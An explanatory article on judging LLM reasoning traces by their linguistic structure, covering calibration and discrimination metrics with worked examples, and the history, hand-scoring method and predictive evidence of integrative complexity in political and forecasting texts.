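# Scoring the epistemic quality of model reasoning traces from linguistic structure

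## What does it mean to score the quality of a reasoning trace?

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a large language model writes while working towards an answer. Scoring its epistemic quality means putting a number on how much reason the text gives for trusting the answer. Psychologists have scored human writing in a similar way since the 1960s. Their main scale, integrative complexity, runs from 1 to 7 and rates how far a text distinguishes several perspectives and connects them, regardless of which side it takes. Now that models write long traces, researchers ask whether comparable features show when an answer is likely to be wrong. Candidate features include the order of the steps and the number of hedges, words like "perhaps" that mark uncertainty.

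Suppose someone asks a model whether Quito or Nairobi lies further from the equator, and the model writes:

> Quito is almost on the equator, at about 0.2 degrees south. Nairobi is close too, perhaps 1.3 degrees south. Only the size of the latitude matters, so Nairobi is further away.

The structure of this trace is how it distinguishes, connects and qualifies its claims: two separate facts, one "perhaps", a rule that joins the facts, and a conclusion. Its content is the claims themselves, which are true or false. If the two latitudes were swapped, the structure would stay the same but the answer would be wrong. If Nairobi were instead placed 1.3 degrees *north*, the trace would contain a false step but still reach the right city. Anyone scoring structure alone would give all three versions the same score. Structural scoring therefore assumes that, across many texts, structure correlates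 with truth strongly enough to be informative.

*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) describes fine-tuning a model on deliberately damaged traces. Wrong digits and wrong final answers did little harm to what the model learned, but inserting, deleting or shuffling steps did a lot. So a model can learn the form of good reasoning from traces with wrong content, which is a reason to be cautious about trusting the form.

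### Properties that someone can check

"Quality" is vague, so it helps to define it with measures that can be checked against correct answers. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the statements turn out true. About 70% of the answers a well-calibrated model gives at 70% confidence should be correct. Discrimination is how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its scale.

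In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) call a trace valid when each step is correct under the rules of its domain and the steps are consistent with one another and with the conclusion. They prefer mechanical checks, such as redoing the arithmetic or running a proof checker, and treat a judge's rating against a rubric as weaker evidence. Validity differs from faithfulness, the degree to which a trace reflects the process that produced the answer, because a model can write out a bad argument it relied on or a good one it never used. It also differs from coherence, which Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, define as each step having its premises earlier in the text. Shuffling the lines of a sound proof leaves each one true but can put a step before its premises, so a reader can no longer see what it follows from.

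A model can have one of these properties without the other. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Its confidence, however, doesn't help a reader tell which answers to doubt. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the opposite in several open models, whose confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well but was far from their actual accuracy.

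A solution can also contain a false step and still reach the right answer. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) looked for the first false step in 237 solutions that three leading models had written to 79 hard physics questions. They found an error in 107 solutions, and 24 of those (22%) still ended in the correct answer. On the benchmark in *GRACE* (2026), which tests reasoning over a supplied text, the corresponding share was 49.5%. Some of those models had fallen back on memorised knowledge that happened to match the right answer, and others had made a mistake and then corrected it. The two tasks are too different for the gap between these figures to mean much, but either figure is large enough to rule out judging the reasoning by the answer alone.

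### Ten answers, worked through

The claim that hedges "predict errors" may mean that they separate right answers from wrong ones, that they help produce calibrated probabilities, or that they flag overconfidence, which is stated confidence above actual accuracy. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others. A small invented data set shows the differences. In it, a model has answered ten questions and stated its confidence in each answer, and a coder has counted the hedges in each trace.

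| Answer | Stated confidence | Hedges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0 | right |
| B | 90% | 1 | right |
| C | 90% | 3 | right |
| D | 90% | 5 | wrong |
| E | 70% | 0 | right |
| F | 70% | 2 | right |
| G | 70% | 1 | wrong |
| H | 70% | 4 | wrong |
| I | 50% | 4 | right |
| J | 50% | 6 | wrong |

Accuracy is 60% and average confidence is 74%, so the model is overconfident by 14 percentage points.

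The **Brier score** is the average squared difference between the probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Answer A contributes $(0.9-1)^2=0.01$. Answer D, a confident mistake, contributes $(0.9-0)^2=0.81$. The ten terms add up to 2.50, which gives a score of 0.25. Brier (1950) devised the measure for rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. His version also counted the "no rain" column, so it ran from 0 to 2. He wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to state anything but their honest belief, and squaring the error achieves this. Someone who believes 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by stating 70%, and a worse 0.30 by stating 100%.

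The usual version of **calibration error** is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, then averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers $n_m$.

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

The model is right 75% of the time when it states 90% confidence, a gap of 0.15, and 50% of the time when it states 70%, a gap of 0.20. There is no gap at 50%. The weighted average is $0.4\times0.15+0.4\times0.20+0.2\times0=0.14$. This result depends on where the analyst draws the bins, and a model can bring it to zero by stating its average accuracy every time.

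A constant 60% would in fact have beaten this model on the Brier score too, with 0.24. A standard decomposition shows why:

$$\text{Brier}=\text{miscalibration}-\text{resolution}+\text{uncertainty}$$

Miscalibration uses the squares of the gaps above and is 0.025 here. Resolution measures how far accuracy at each confidence level departs from the overall 60%, and is 0.015 here. Uncertainty depends only on the share of right answers, $0.6\times0.4=0.24$. The model's overconfidence hurt its score more than its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones helped. Calibration error alone doesn't measure resolution. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three ways of reading a model's confidence. Their calibration errors were statistically indistinguishable, at 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, but one had more than double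 the resolution of another.

**AUROC** is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count half, and guessing gives 0.5. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. When answers are ranked by stated confidence, the right answer is ahead in 11 pairs and tied in 8, so the AUROC is $15/24$, about 0.63. When they are ranked by fewest hedges, the right answer is ahead in 19 pairs and tied in 2, which gives $20/24$, or 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the answers, so adding five points to every stated confidence leaves it unchanged but raises the calibration error to 0.19.

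The usefulness of a given AUROC depends on the application. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, found that published values for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. Cutting the errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers required withholding 52% of the correct ones too. With an AUROC of 0.85, about 28% of the correct answers were still withheld.

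The correlation coefficient $r$ runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Here it is −0.57 between hedge count and correctness, and 0.22 between stated confidence and correctness. Unlike AUROC, $r$ shifts when a single trace has an extreme count.

Hedge counts separate right traces from wrong ones better than the model's own confidence does (0.83 against 0.63). To convert the counts into probabilities, we can split the ten traces by number of hedges. Four of the five traces with at most two hedges are right, compared with two of the five with three or more. Assigning these groups probabilities of 80% and 40% improves the Brier score.

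| Probabilities | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| 60% for every answer | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 80% or 40%, by hedge count | 0.20 | 0 | 0.71 |

The last row overstates the method's performance, because the 80% and 40% come from the same ten answers used to score them. A fair test needs new answers. The split also discards the differences within each half, which lowers AUROC from 0.83 to 0.71.

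The model's average confidence is 78% on the lightly hedged traces, and 80% of those answers are right. Its average confidence is 70% on the heavily hedged traces, but only 40% of those answers are right, so all of the overconfidence in this data set is in the heavily hedged traces. If the model had stated 80% confidence for the lightly hedged answers and 40% for the others, the hedge count would still separate right answers from wrong ones equally well, but it would flag no overconfidence.

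### Between models, between questions, between attempts

People who take sleeping tablets tend to sleep less than people who don't, yet the same person sleeps more after taking one. *Investigating the Functional Utility of the Left Parietal ERP Old/New Effect*, a study of memory and brain activity, uses this example to show that a relation found across people can be reversed within each person. The relation between a trace feature and reasoning quality could likewise reverse depending on whether the comparison is between people or models, between questions, or between several attempts at one question.

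Take five attempts at an easy question and five at a hard one.

| | Right attempts | Wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 4, with 2 hedges each | 1, with 1 hedge |
| Hard question | 1, with 6 hedges | 4, with 5 hedges each |

When attempts at the same question are compared, the right one has more hedges than the wrong one in all eight possible pairs. Pooling all ten attempts reverses the pattern. The right attempts then average 2.8 hedges and the wrong ones 4.2, so fewer hedges appears to predict a right answer, with an AUROC of 0.64. The pooled figure reflects the difficulty of the questions. Differences between models can also distort the comparison, because one model may hedge more than another and also be right more often, even if each hedges most on the questions it gets wrong.

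Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) argues that it is more common than psychologists suppose and most likely when someone applies a conclusion from one level to another. A milder form, in which the relation vanishes instead of reversing, has been found in language models. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in eight languages by corrupting their written reasoning and checking whether the answers changed. The models relied more on that reasoning in languages where they were less confident, but within a language, their less confident answers relied on it no more than the rest.

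The distinction has practical costs. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, had models attempt each question many times and then vote, with each attempt weighted by the model's confidence in it. A confidence of 0.95 on every attempt at an easy question and 0.05 on every attempt at a hard one can be perfectly calibrated and still useless for such a vote, since it never favours one attempt over another. They therefore measured within-question discrimination:

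$$\text{WQD}=\frac{\text{same-question pairs where the right attempt has higher confidence}}{\text{all same-question pairs of one right and one wrong attempt}}$$

Across nine models and four data sets, a yes-or-no self-rating was the best-calibrated method, with a calibration error of 0.005, but its WQD was only 52.2%, and it reduced the number of attempts needed for a given accuracy by 10%. A method based on the probability the model assigns to its answer being true had a higher calibration error, 0.030, but its WQD was 62.3%, and it reduced the number of attempts by 46%.

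Researchers can also remove differences between questions before computing correlations. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) generated 16 traces per question and subtracted the question's average from each trace's value for features such as length. Hard questions draw longer traces and more errors, so without this step a correlation between length and error might reflect difficulty alone. Choosing among attempts at the same question requires the within-question relation, but a feature that only tracks difficulty can still help someone decide which answers to send to a human reviewer.

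### Reliability and validity

All of this assumes that the score is sound. Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same result when another coder, or the same coder on another day, applies it to the same text. Predictive validity is how well the score forecasts a later outcome, such as whether an answer proves right. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as careful reasoning.

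For reliability between two coders the common statistic is Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance. With $p_o$ for observed agreement and $p_e$ for chance agreement,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

If two coders sort ten traces into "hedged" and "plain" and agree on eight, their kappa still depends on how many traces each calls hedged. If each calls five hedged, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is $(0.8-0.5)/0.5=0.6$. If each calls nine hedged, chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa drops to −0.11.

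Annotators agree less as the judgment gets finer. In the pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, 86% on whether the trace contained an error, and 43% on which step was the first false one. These percentages come from only 18 traces and aren't corrected for chance agreement, as kappa would be. Still, they suggest that step validity, the property closest to what most people mean by good reasoning, is also the hardest to label consistently.

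Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, illustrate the difference between predictive and construct validity with an imagined test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The correlation is enough to show that X predicts sweating, but not that it measures *proneness to anxiety*, because X might measure academic ambition instead. To support the anxiety interpretation, Cronbach and Meehl would want X to correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness and with an existing anxiety scale, and to have almost no correlation with social class or career aims.

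Similarly, an AUROC of 0.83 on fresh answers would justify using a hedge count to pick answers for review, but it would not show that the count measures caution. The count might track the difficulty of the question, or the length of the trace, since longer texts contain more of every kind of word. Builders of AI tests often leave this question open. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity. Cronbach and Meehl considered the matter practical because counsellors have to make predictions in situations where nobody has yet measured the correlation. Likewise, if a hedge count works on one model's mathematics, that is little reason to trust it on another model's forecasts unless someone knows what the count measures.

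## How is integrative complexity scored by hand?

Unlike a bare hedge count, integrative complexity started from a theory of what it should measure. Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert (1992), in *Conceptual/integrative complexity*, trace it to the psychologist George Kelly, who argued in 1955 that people interpret the world through personal constructs, the dimensions on which they compare people and events. In 1961 Harvey, Hunt and Schroder developed this into conceptual systems theory, in which children pass through four stages of increasingly complex thought and can get stuck at any of the first three. Schroder, Driver and Streufert dropped the stages in 1967 and treated complexity as a continuum, but still regarded it as a fairly stable personality trait, which they called conceptual complexity.

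Psychologists measured the trait with a sentence-completion test. Participants wrote a short paragraph from each of several openings about conflict with other people, uncertainty and authority, such as "When I am criticized...", "When I don't know what to do..." and "Rules...". A coder rated each paragraph from 1 to 7. Participants often had only a minute or two per paragraph, and in most studies the majority of scores fell between 1 and 2. Later versions allowed up to ten minutes.

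In 1976 Peter Suedfeld and a colleague, Rank, studied revolutionary leaders by applying the scale to texts that had not been written for psychologists. In 1977 Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock scored government statements from international crises, and researchers later scored speeches, letters and diaries. Using existing texts let them study people who had died or were too powerful to be tested.

### From a trait to a text

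The move to archives also changed what the score described. *The cognitive processing of politics and politicians* (2010), Suedfeld's review of this research, calls integrative complexity the "state counterpart" of the older trait, because it applies to what someone wrote at a particular time and in a particular situation. For example, *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance* (Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock, 2003) reports that the Confederate general Robert E. Lee's average fell from 4.60 at the battle of Antietam to 1.50 at Spotsylvania, as the war turned against the South, and recovered once he had decided to surrender. A swing of that size would look like measurement error in a test of a stable trait, but here it counts as a real change in complexity.

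Even on the sentence-completion test, scores depended on the subject matter as well as on a trait of the person. When people took the test twice, their scores correlated at 0.8 to 0.9 or more if the sentence openings came from the same area of life, but only at about 0.4 to 0.7 if the areas differed.

Scoring a wider choice of texts gave researchers less control over what they scored. Everyone who sat the test responded to the same openings, whereas politicians choose their topics, write for an audience and employ speechwriters. They may also simplify on purpose to look firm, or add complexity to look reasonable. Researchers can check for this by comparing public statements with private papers. The 2003 chapter lists five such comparisons, of which two found the difference that posturing would produce and three did not. Tetlock (1984), in *Cognitive Style and Political Belief Systems in the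 British House of Commons*, reduced the problem by scoring confidential interviews with 89 members of Parliament, some of whom criticised their own party and even themselves.

### The procedure

*The conceptual/integrative complexity scoring manual* (1992), by Baker-Brown and colleagues, gives the standard instructions. A researcher gathers every usable paragraph from the source, then draws at least five at random for each person and period. The average of the paragraphs' scores becomes one data point. Tetlock drew ten passages per politician, each about 80 words long. Someone other than the scorers removes names, dates and other clues as far as possible, so that the scorers don't know whose words they are reading.

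Each score covers a stretch of text about one idea. This is usually a paragraph, but the coder may split a long paragraph or join several short ones.

Next the coder decides whether the passage can be scored. Quotations, proverbs, clichés and ironic remarks cannot, and neither can pure description, because the scale rates how a writer evaluates something. One practice passage in the University of British Columbia's *Complexity Scoring Guidelines* recounts events involving a pope. It was scorable only because it mentioned the pope's "graciousness" and "friendly statements", and its official score is 1. By the same rule, a reasoning trace that only carries out arithmetic would probably be unscorable, but one that weighs up a forecast could be scored.

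The coder then looks for differentiation, meaning at least two dimensions or viewpoints that the writer treats as legitimate. Raising an objection only to reject it doesn't count, nor does describing a sequence of events, listing reasons for a single opinion, or sorting cases by whether they meet a condition. An exception or a qualification ("it just depends") scores a 2 because it suggests another perspective without stating it.

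If the passage is differentiated, the coder looks for integration, a statement of how the dimensions relate. The writer might describe a trade-off, show how two causes act together, or explain why reasonable people see the same event differently. A one-way effect doesn't count as integration. In one practice passage, tiresome admirers of the poet Tennyson have influenced the writer's opinion, but under the guidelines this is simple cause and effect. A passage with ten unconnected considerations still scores 3.

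The manual defines the odd scores and uses the even ones for transitions, where a passage implies the feature needed for the next level but doesn't state it.

| Score | Differentiation | Integration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None; the writer judges by a single standard | None |
| 2 | Implied, often by a qualification | None |
| 3 | Explicit | None |
| 4 | Explicit | Implied |
| 5 | Explicit | Explicit, for example as a trade-off |
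| 6 | Explicit | Explicit, with a general principle implied |
| 7 | Explicit | A stated general principle explains how the relations work, and perhaps where they stop holding |

Robertson, Aiello and Quercia (2019), in *The Language of Dialogue Is Complex*, point out that these levels are ordered categories, not equal units. Going from 2 to 3 makes differentiation explicit, while going from 3 to 4 adds integration, and there is no reason to think the two steps are the same size. Researchers usually average the scores, which treats the steps as equal. An average of 3 could come from five passages that each present two perspectives and score 3, or from three flat assertions scored 1 and two fully integrated arguments scored 5 and 7.

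### One forecast at four levels

Suppose several people answer the question "Will the city's new metro line open by the end of next year, as planned?" The passages below are invented. The first would score 1:

> The line will open on time. The work is nearly finished, as anyone who walks past a station can see. People who predict delays have never built anything.

The writer considers only the progress of the work and dismisses other opinions. Adding "unless the last tests turn something up" would probably raise the score to 2.

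For a 3, the writer has to recognise a second dimension:

> The tunnels and stations are finished, which points to an opening on time. The signalling has failed two safety tests, which points to a delay.

The writer treats both construction and safety testing as relevant and dismisses neither, but doesn't say how one affects the other. A remark that the date and the tests "will be hard to reconcile" would hint at a connection and might earn a 4.

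A passage that scores 5 makes the connection explicit:

> The tunnels and stations are finished, but the signalling has failed two safety tests. The operator would have to either cut the testing short or miss the opening date. It will probably compromise by opening half the line on time and the rest a few months later.

The second sentence states a trade-off, and the third proposes a way to settle it. Unlike the previous passage, this one relates the facts about the metro to each other, though it contains no more of them.

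To reach 7, the writer needs a broader principle that explains when the trade-off goes one way or the other:

> When a project is late, the balance between speed and testing depends on who is hurt by a delay and who is blamed for a failure. Just before an election, a missed date hurts the minister most, so the operator will feel pressure to cut the tests short. After an accident on another line, a failure would hurt more, and the same minister would accept a delay. Each choice also affects the next, because a botched opening makes inspectors stricter and later stages slower. The line will probably open on time if the vote comes soon after the planned date, and late if the vote is years away.

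The first sentence states the principle. The next two use it to explain why the same minister would make opposite choices in different circumstances, and the fourth shows how the parts of the system affect one another over time. If the passage ended after the second sentence, it would barely develop the principle, and a coder might score it 6. Tetlock gives a similar example of a 7, in which a politician describes the tension between funding welfare and stimulating business, says that no simple rule resolves it, and explains that the balance shifts from year to year with the pound, trade and unemployment.

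Real passages are often less clear-cut. The 2003 chapter's example of a 7 is a statement that a discussion will help a party "turn the passive situation into an active one" and understand the economic laws of socialism. A newcomer could easily mistake the statement for a string of slogans.

Any of the four metro forecasts could turn out to be right, including the first. Tetlock notes that Karl Marx and Adam Smith both argued in highly complex terms for opposite economic systems. The scoring rules don't establish whether people with higher scores judge better.

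### Why coders can't count keywords

The passage that scores 3 above has no "but", "however" or "on the other hand". The sentence "On the one hand the line will open on time, and on the other hand only a fool would doubt it" would score 1, even though it contains a classic marker of balance.

The manual lists some expressions as "content flags", which are cues for the coder to look more closely. "Absolutely" and "everyone agrees" suggest a score of 1, while "nevertheless" and "on the other hand" suggest a 3. But Suedfeld and colleagues stress that a flag is neither necessary nor sufficient for a score. Robertson and colleagues quote the manual's warning that scoring "cannot be reduced to" simple content analysis. Developers of automated scoring have since tested that claim.

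The practice passages show that flags can suggest a score that is too high or too low. In one, the word "also" leads some learners to think the writer has named a second feature of "PTV". None of them can say what it is, and the correct score is 1 because the passage doesn't contain one. Another passage includes the statement "It is hopeless to change it", which sounds like a 1. It gets a 3 because the writer goes on to call the situation "highly explosive", and the official scorers treat "hopeless" and "highly explosive" as two different judgments of it. That reading is debatable, but a scorer couldn't have reached it from a list of keywords.

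Length is a poor substitute too. In Tetlock's interviews, passage length and score had a correlation of 0.16, so length accounted for less than 3% of the variation in scores. Suedfeld and colleagues also cite a 1990 study in which higher scores were associated with more words, longer sentences and longer words, but these explained only a small part of the differences in scores.

### Dialectical and elaborative complexity

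The psychologist Lucian Conway and colleagues later added a distinction between two ways of being complex. Dialectical complexity comes from weighing perspectives that conflict. The metro passage that scores 3 is dialectical, since the finished tunnels and the failed tests point to different answers. Elaborative complexity comes from developing several reasons for the same side:

> The tunnels and stations are finished, so there is little building work left to go wrong. The operator has also trained its drivers early, which removes the usual cause of late openings. Both suggest that the line will open on time.

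This could also score 3, but it never considers that the line might be late. A reader therefore can't tell from the overall score whether the writer has looked at the case against the conclusion. *Politicized climate change communication* (Repke, 2015) cites work by Conway's group in which people with stronger attitudes showed more elaborative but less dialectical complexity.

Coders give each passage three scores from 1 to 7, one for overall complexity and one for each of the two kinds. At least one of the scores for the two kinds must equal the overall score, and the match shows which kind of complexity is responsible for it.

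Repke used the method on 147 paragraphs from 30 online articles about climate change, half from Fox News and half from MSNBC. Repke hypothesized that Fox would present more conflicting views and MSNBC more support for a single view. The averages leaned that way, but neither difference was statistically significant. Fox averaged 1.48 for dialectical complexity and MSNBC 1.39, while for elaborative complexity Fox averaged 1.55 and MSNBC 1.64. All four averages were close to the bottom of the scale, so there was little complexity of either kind to compare.

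Elaborative complexity also seems harder to score consistently than dialectical complexity. Repke measured agreement between coders with alpha, where 1 means perfect consistency, and found 0.82 for the overall score, 0.78 for dialectical complexity and 0.73 for elaborative complexity. These values probably overstate agreement somewhat, because Repke had already replaced any score more than two points from the coders' average with that average. One likely difficulty is that well-developed reasons for one opinion count as differentiation but a list of reasons doesn't, so the coder has to decide whether the reasons are developed enough to count.

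### Training and agreement

Coders traditionally learned the method at a workshop lasting several days to two weeks, where they argued over difficult passages under an expert's guidance. By the early 2000s they could also teach themselves. The University of British Columbia's *Integrative Complexity Training READ ME!*, a guide from Suedfeld's laboratory, tells learners to read the manual, score sets of deliberately awkward practice passages and check their answers after each set. They then take a test alone and send in their scores. Those who fail can take a second test.

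The usual threshold is a correlation of at least 0.85 with an expert's scores, and the laboratory expects independent coders to reach the same correlation with each other in later research. Published studies come close to this level. Tetlock's three coders, who didn't know the hypotheses or who the speakers were, had an average correlation of 0.84 and settled their disagreements by discussion.

The 1992 chapter gives 85% agreement as an alternative to the correlation threshold, but the two are not equivalent. A coder who scored every passage exactly one point above the expert would have a perfect correlation and no agreement. Such an offset matters little when one team compares its own texts, since every score is off by the same amount, but it matters more when someone compares averages from different teams or wants to know whether a particular text deserves a 3.

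The test also reveals more about the bottom of the scale than the top. Robertson and colleagues list the official scores of its 30 passages:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 5 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

A coder could qualify after seeing only one passage scored 6 and one scored 7. This is understandable because high scores are rare in most material, but it leaves little evidence that a qualified coder can recognise the most complex reasoning.

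Even experts disagree about passages that fall between two adjacent scores. One practice passage had an official score of 3 for years, until participants at a workshop in May 2000 decided that its last sentence hinted at a broader framework. The guidelines now list both 3 and 4 as acceptable for that passage, and both 4 and 5 for another. According to the guidelines, scoring is "to a large degree, dependent upon the scorer's interpretation of the material". They also warn coders not to read in a qualification that the writer never made because of their own opinions on the topic.

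Hand scoring takes a lot of work. Repke's six coders each gave three scores to 147 paragraphs, a total of 2,646 judgments for 30 news articles. Few people are trained to do it. The University of British Columbia's *Suedfeld's Integrative Complexity Research* put registrations for its online workshop at about 20 a year in 2004. Kannan Ambili (2014), in *Automated Scoring of Integrative Complexity Using Machine Learning and Natural Language Processing*, calls manual scoring "time-consuming, laborious and expensive" and gives this as the reason for trying to automate it.

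## Do people who reason with more integrative complexity judge better?

Coders give higher scores to writing that weighs several perspectives, whether or not its conclusion is right. To test whether high scorers judge better, researchers have compared scores with later events, such as whether a leader stayed in power, whether a crisis ended in war and whether a forecast came true. Only the forecasts have a clear right answer, since a leader can keep power through ruthlessness and war is occasionally the better choice.

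### Revolutions and international crises

In 1976 Suedfeld and Rank compared what revolutionary leaders wrote before and after taking power. According to a 2003 chapter by Suedfeld and colleagues, the leaders who lasted had moved from fairly low to higher complexity. Those who didn't make this change were more likely to lose their position or the respect of later generations. Studies of elected politicians found a similar pattern, which suggests that complexity helps people govern but doesn't necessarily help them win power.

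However, holding power may itself raise a person's score. In Canada, members of the governing party gave more complex speeches than opposition members did, perhaps because a government has to defend its compromises while its critics can just attack them. A revolutionary who was already losing influence might have kept writing as simply as someone out of power. In that case, the failing career would explain the low score.

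In *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises*, Suedfeld and Tetlock (1977) scored messages from government leaders in five crises. Two led to war, in 1914 and in Korea in 1950. The other three ended peacefully: the 1911 confrontation at Agadir in Morocco, the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Complexity was significantly lower in the crises that led to war. It fell toward the climax of the 1914 crisis and rose toward the climax of the Cuban one. According to the 2003 chapter, it also fell before the Korean War and held steady or rose in all three peaceful cases.

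In a companion study, *War, Peace, and Integrative Complexity*, Suedfeld, Tetlock and Ramirez (1977) analyzed UN General Assembly speeches about the Middle East from twenty of the years between 1947 and 1976. Israeli, Arab and American speeches became simpler in the months before the wars of 1948, 1956, 1967 and 1973, but Soviet speeches did not.

These are small samples of famous events, chosen by researchers who knew how each had ended. Morrison (2023), in *The integrative complexity of the heads of government*, ran a much larger test, using software that approximates the hand scores to rate 1.3 million paragraphs by 95 American, British and Russian or Soviet leaders. Their countries took part in 175 international crises between 1918 and 2019, and Morrison had enough text for 142 of them.

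Complexity was again low before a crisis began. The regression coefficient was −1.07, which in a logistic model means that the odds of a crisis in the following two months were about a third as high when complexity was one point higher. One point is a big difference here, because the scores for individual crises ranged only from 1.29 to 2.58.

Morrison also rated each country's response from 1, for words or inaction, to 4, for violence. Lower complexity was associated with harsher responses. The coefficient was −0.81, so the predicted response was about one point milder for the most complex crisis than for the simplest. The association was no longer significant once Morrison controlled for how grave the threat was and whether a violent act had triggered the crisis.

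### Why a fall before war doesn't show that simple thinking caused it

Morrison's last result points to one alternative explanation, that the same event can affect both a leader's language and their response. If an enemy attacks, a leader may speak more simply and also be more likely to fight back. Simple language and fighting back would then be correlated even if simple thinking had no influence on the decision.

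A leader may also decide on war first and simplify afterwards, either because there is no longer any need to explore the alternatives or because the leader wants to sound firm. Suedfeld and Bluck's 1988 study of surprise attacks fits this explanation. Both governments were in the same dispute, but only the attacker knew that an attack was coming, and according to the 2003 chapter, complexity fell beforehand in the attacker but not in the victim.

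A later study of the Kennedy administration's documents from the Cuban missile crisis found that complexity first rose, as officials grasped the problem and weighed solutions, and then fell as their options seemed to run out. It didn't fall for John and Robert Kennedy, the only members of the group who knew of a secret agreement to trade Soviet missiles in Cuba for American ones in Turkey. The study interprets the fall as exhaustion. But a compromise is also easier to write about when you know one exists, so the brothers' scores may reflect what they knew rather than how well they were thinking.

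A fall in complexity can still be a useful warning. Suedfeld (2010), in *The Complexity Construct in Political Psychology*, scored statements that Georgia's president, Mikheil Saakashvili, made before and during the 2008 war with Russia, and found that their complexity closely followed the rise and fall in tension. An intelligence analyst could use such a signal without knowing what causes it. But anyone who wants to prevent wars by training leaders to think more complexly needs evidence that complex thinking affects the outcome, which archival correlations don't provide.

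They also provide little evidence about whether the leaders chose well. Morrison's 2024 dissertation, *The relationship between political leaders' integrative complexity and the use of violence*, compares two theories. In one, complex leaders avoid violence because they are better at finding arrangements both sides can accept. In the other, simple leaders avoid it because their opponents believe their threats. Lower complexity was associated with more violence, hostility and deaths, which favours the first theory. But complexity was not significantly related to how successful the country was when the crisis ended, which is the outcome closest to a measure of good judgment.

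### Foxes, hedgehogs and 28,000 forecasts

Forecasts give a more direct test. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock asked experts to predict political and economic events. The Long Now Foundation's summary of one of his talks (2007) gives the totals as 284 experts and 28,000 forecasts. For each question, the experts rated the likelihood of three outcomes from 0 to 10, typically no change, an increase in something such as economic growth, or a decrease. Tetlock could then compare the ratings with what happened and calculate both calibration and discrimination.

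Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that experts' accuracy correlated most strongly with how they thought. Accuracy had no significant relation to education, years of experience, access to classified information or position on the left-right spectrum, and famous experts did slightly worse than obscure ones.

Tetlock used a questionnaire to place experts on a scale between hedgehogs and foxes, two types he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while foxes know many small things, distrust grand theories and combine evidence that may conflict. In *Expert Political judgment*, a set of notes on Tetlock's book, Collins reports that foxes had better calibration and discrimination, and were better at updating their beliefs when events went against them.

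The best-known result in Tetlock's book concerns the questionnaire rather than integrative complexity. Foxes seem likely to score high on integrative complexity, and Tetlock did have coders score the thoughts that experts wrote down about their forecasts, but the two measures aren't interchangeable. According to Collins, foxes are also more willing to change their minds and more likely to remember past mistakes. A coder can't see either habit in a single paragraph, so an expert could score 5 for a balanced forecast and later refuse to revise it.

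The fox result also comes from comparing different people, so it doesn't show whether the same expert forecasts better when writing in a more complex way. Researchers have since tested the text more directly by scoring the written rationales from forecasting tournaments.

### When complexity gets in the way

Complex thinkers are particularly susceptible to irrelevant information. *Flattering and Unflattering Personality Portraits of Integratively Simple and Complex Managers* (Tetlock, Peterson and Berry, 1993) describes earlier experiments by Tetlock and Boettger in which people made predictions from a mixture of useful and useless evidence. Complex thinkers were especially likely to find some relevance in the useless evidence and therefore make less confident predictions, an effect psychologists call dilution.

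Dilution by irrelevant information worsens a well-calibrated forecast but can, by accident, improve an overconfident one. If a strong clue makes an event 90% likely, but a forecaster reads irrelevant background and says 70% instead of 90%, the expected Brier score worsens from 0.09 to 0.13. If the clue makes the event only 70% likely, the same change improves the expected score from 0.25 to 0.21.

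This might explain part of the foxes' advantage in calibration, since moderate forecasts do well when most experts are overconfident. But it can't easily explain their advantage in discrimination, because moving every forecast towards the middle doesn't change the order of the forecasts.

Complex thinking can also delay a decision. Tetlock and colleagues cite a 1992 finding that complex thinkers tended to procrastinate or pass the decision to someone else when costs and benefits were hard to balance. A simpler thinker who stops earlier may lose little if further thought wouldn't have changed the choice.

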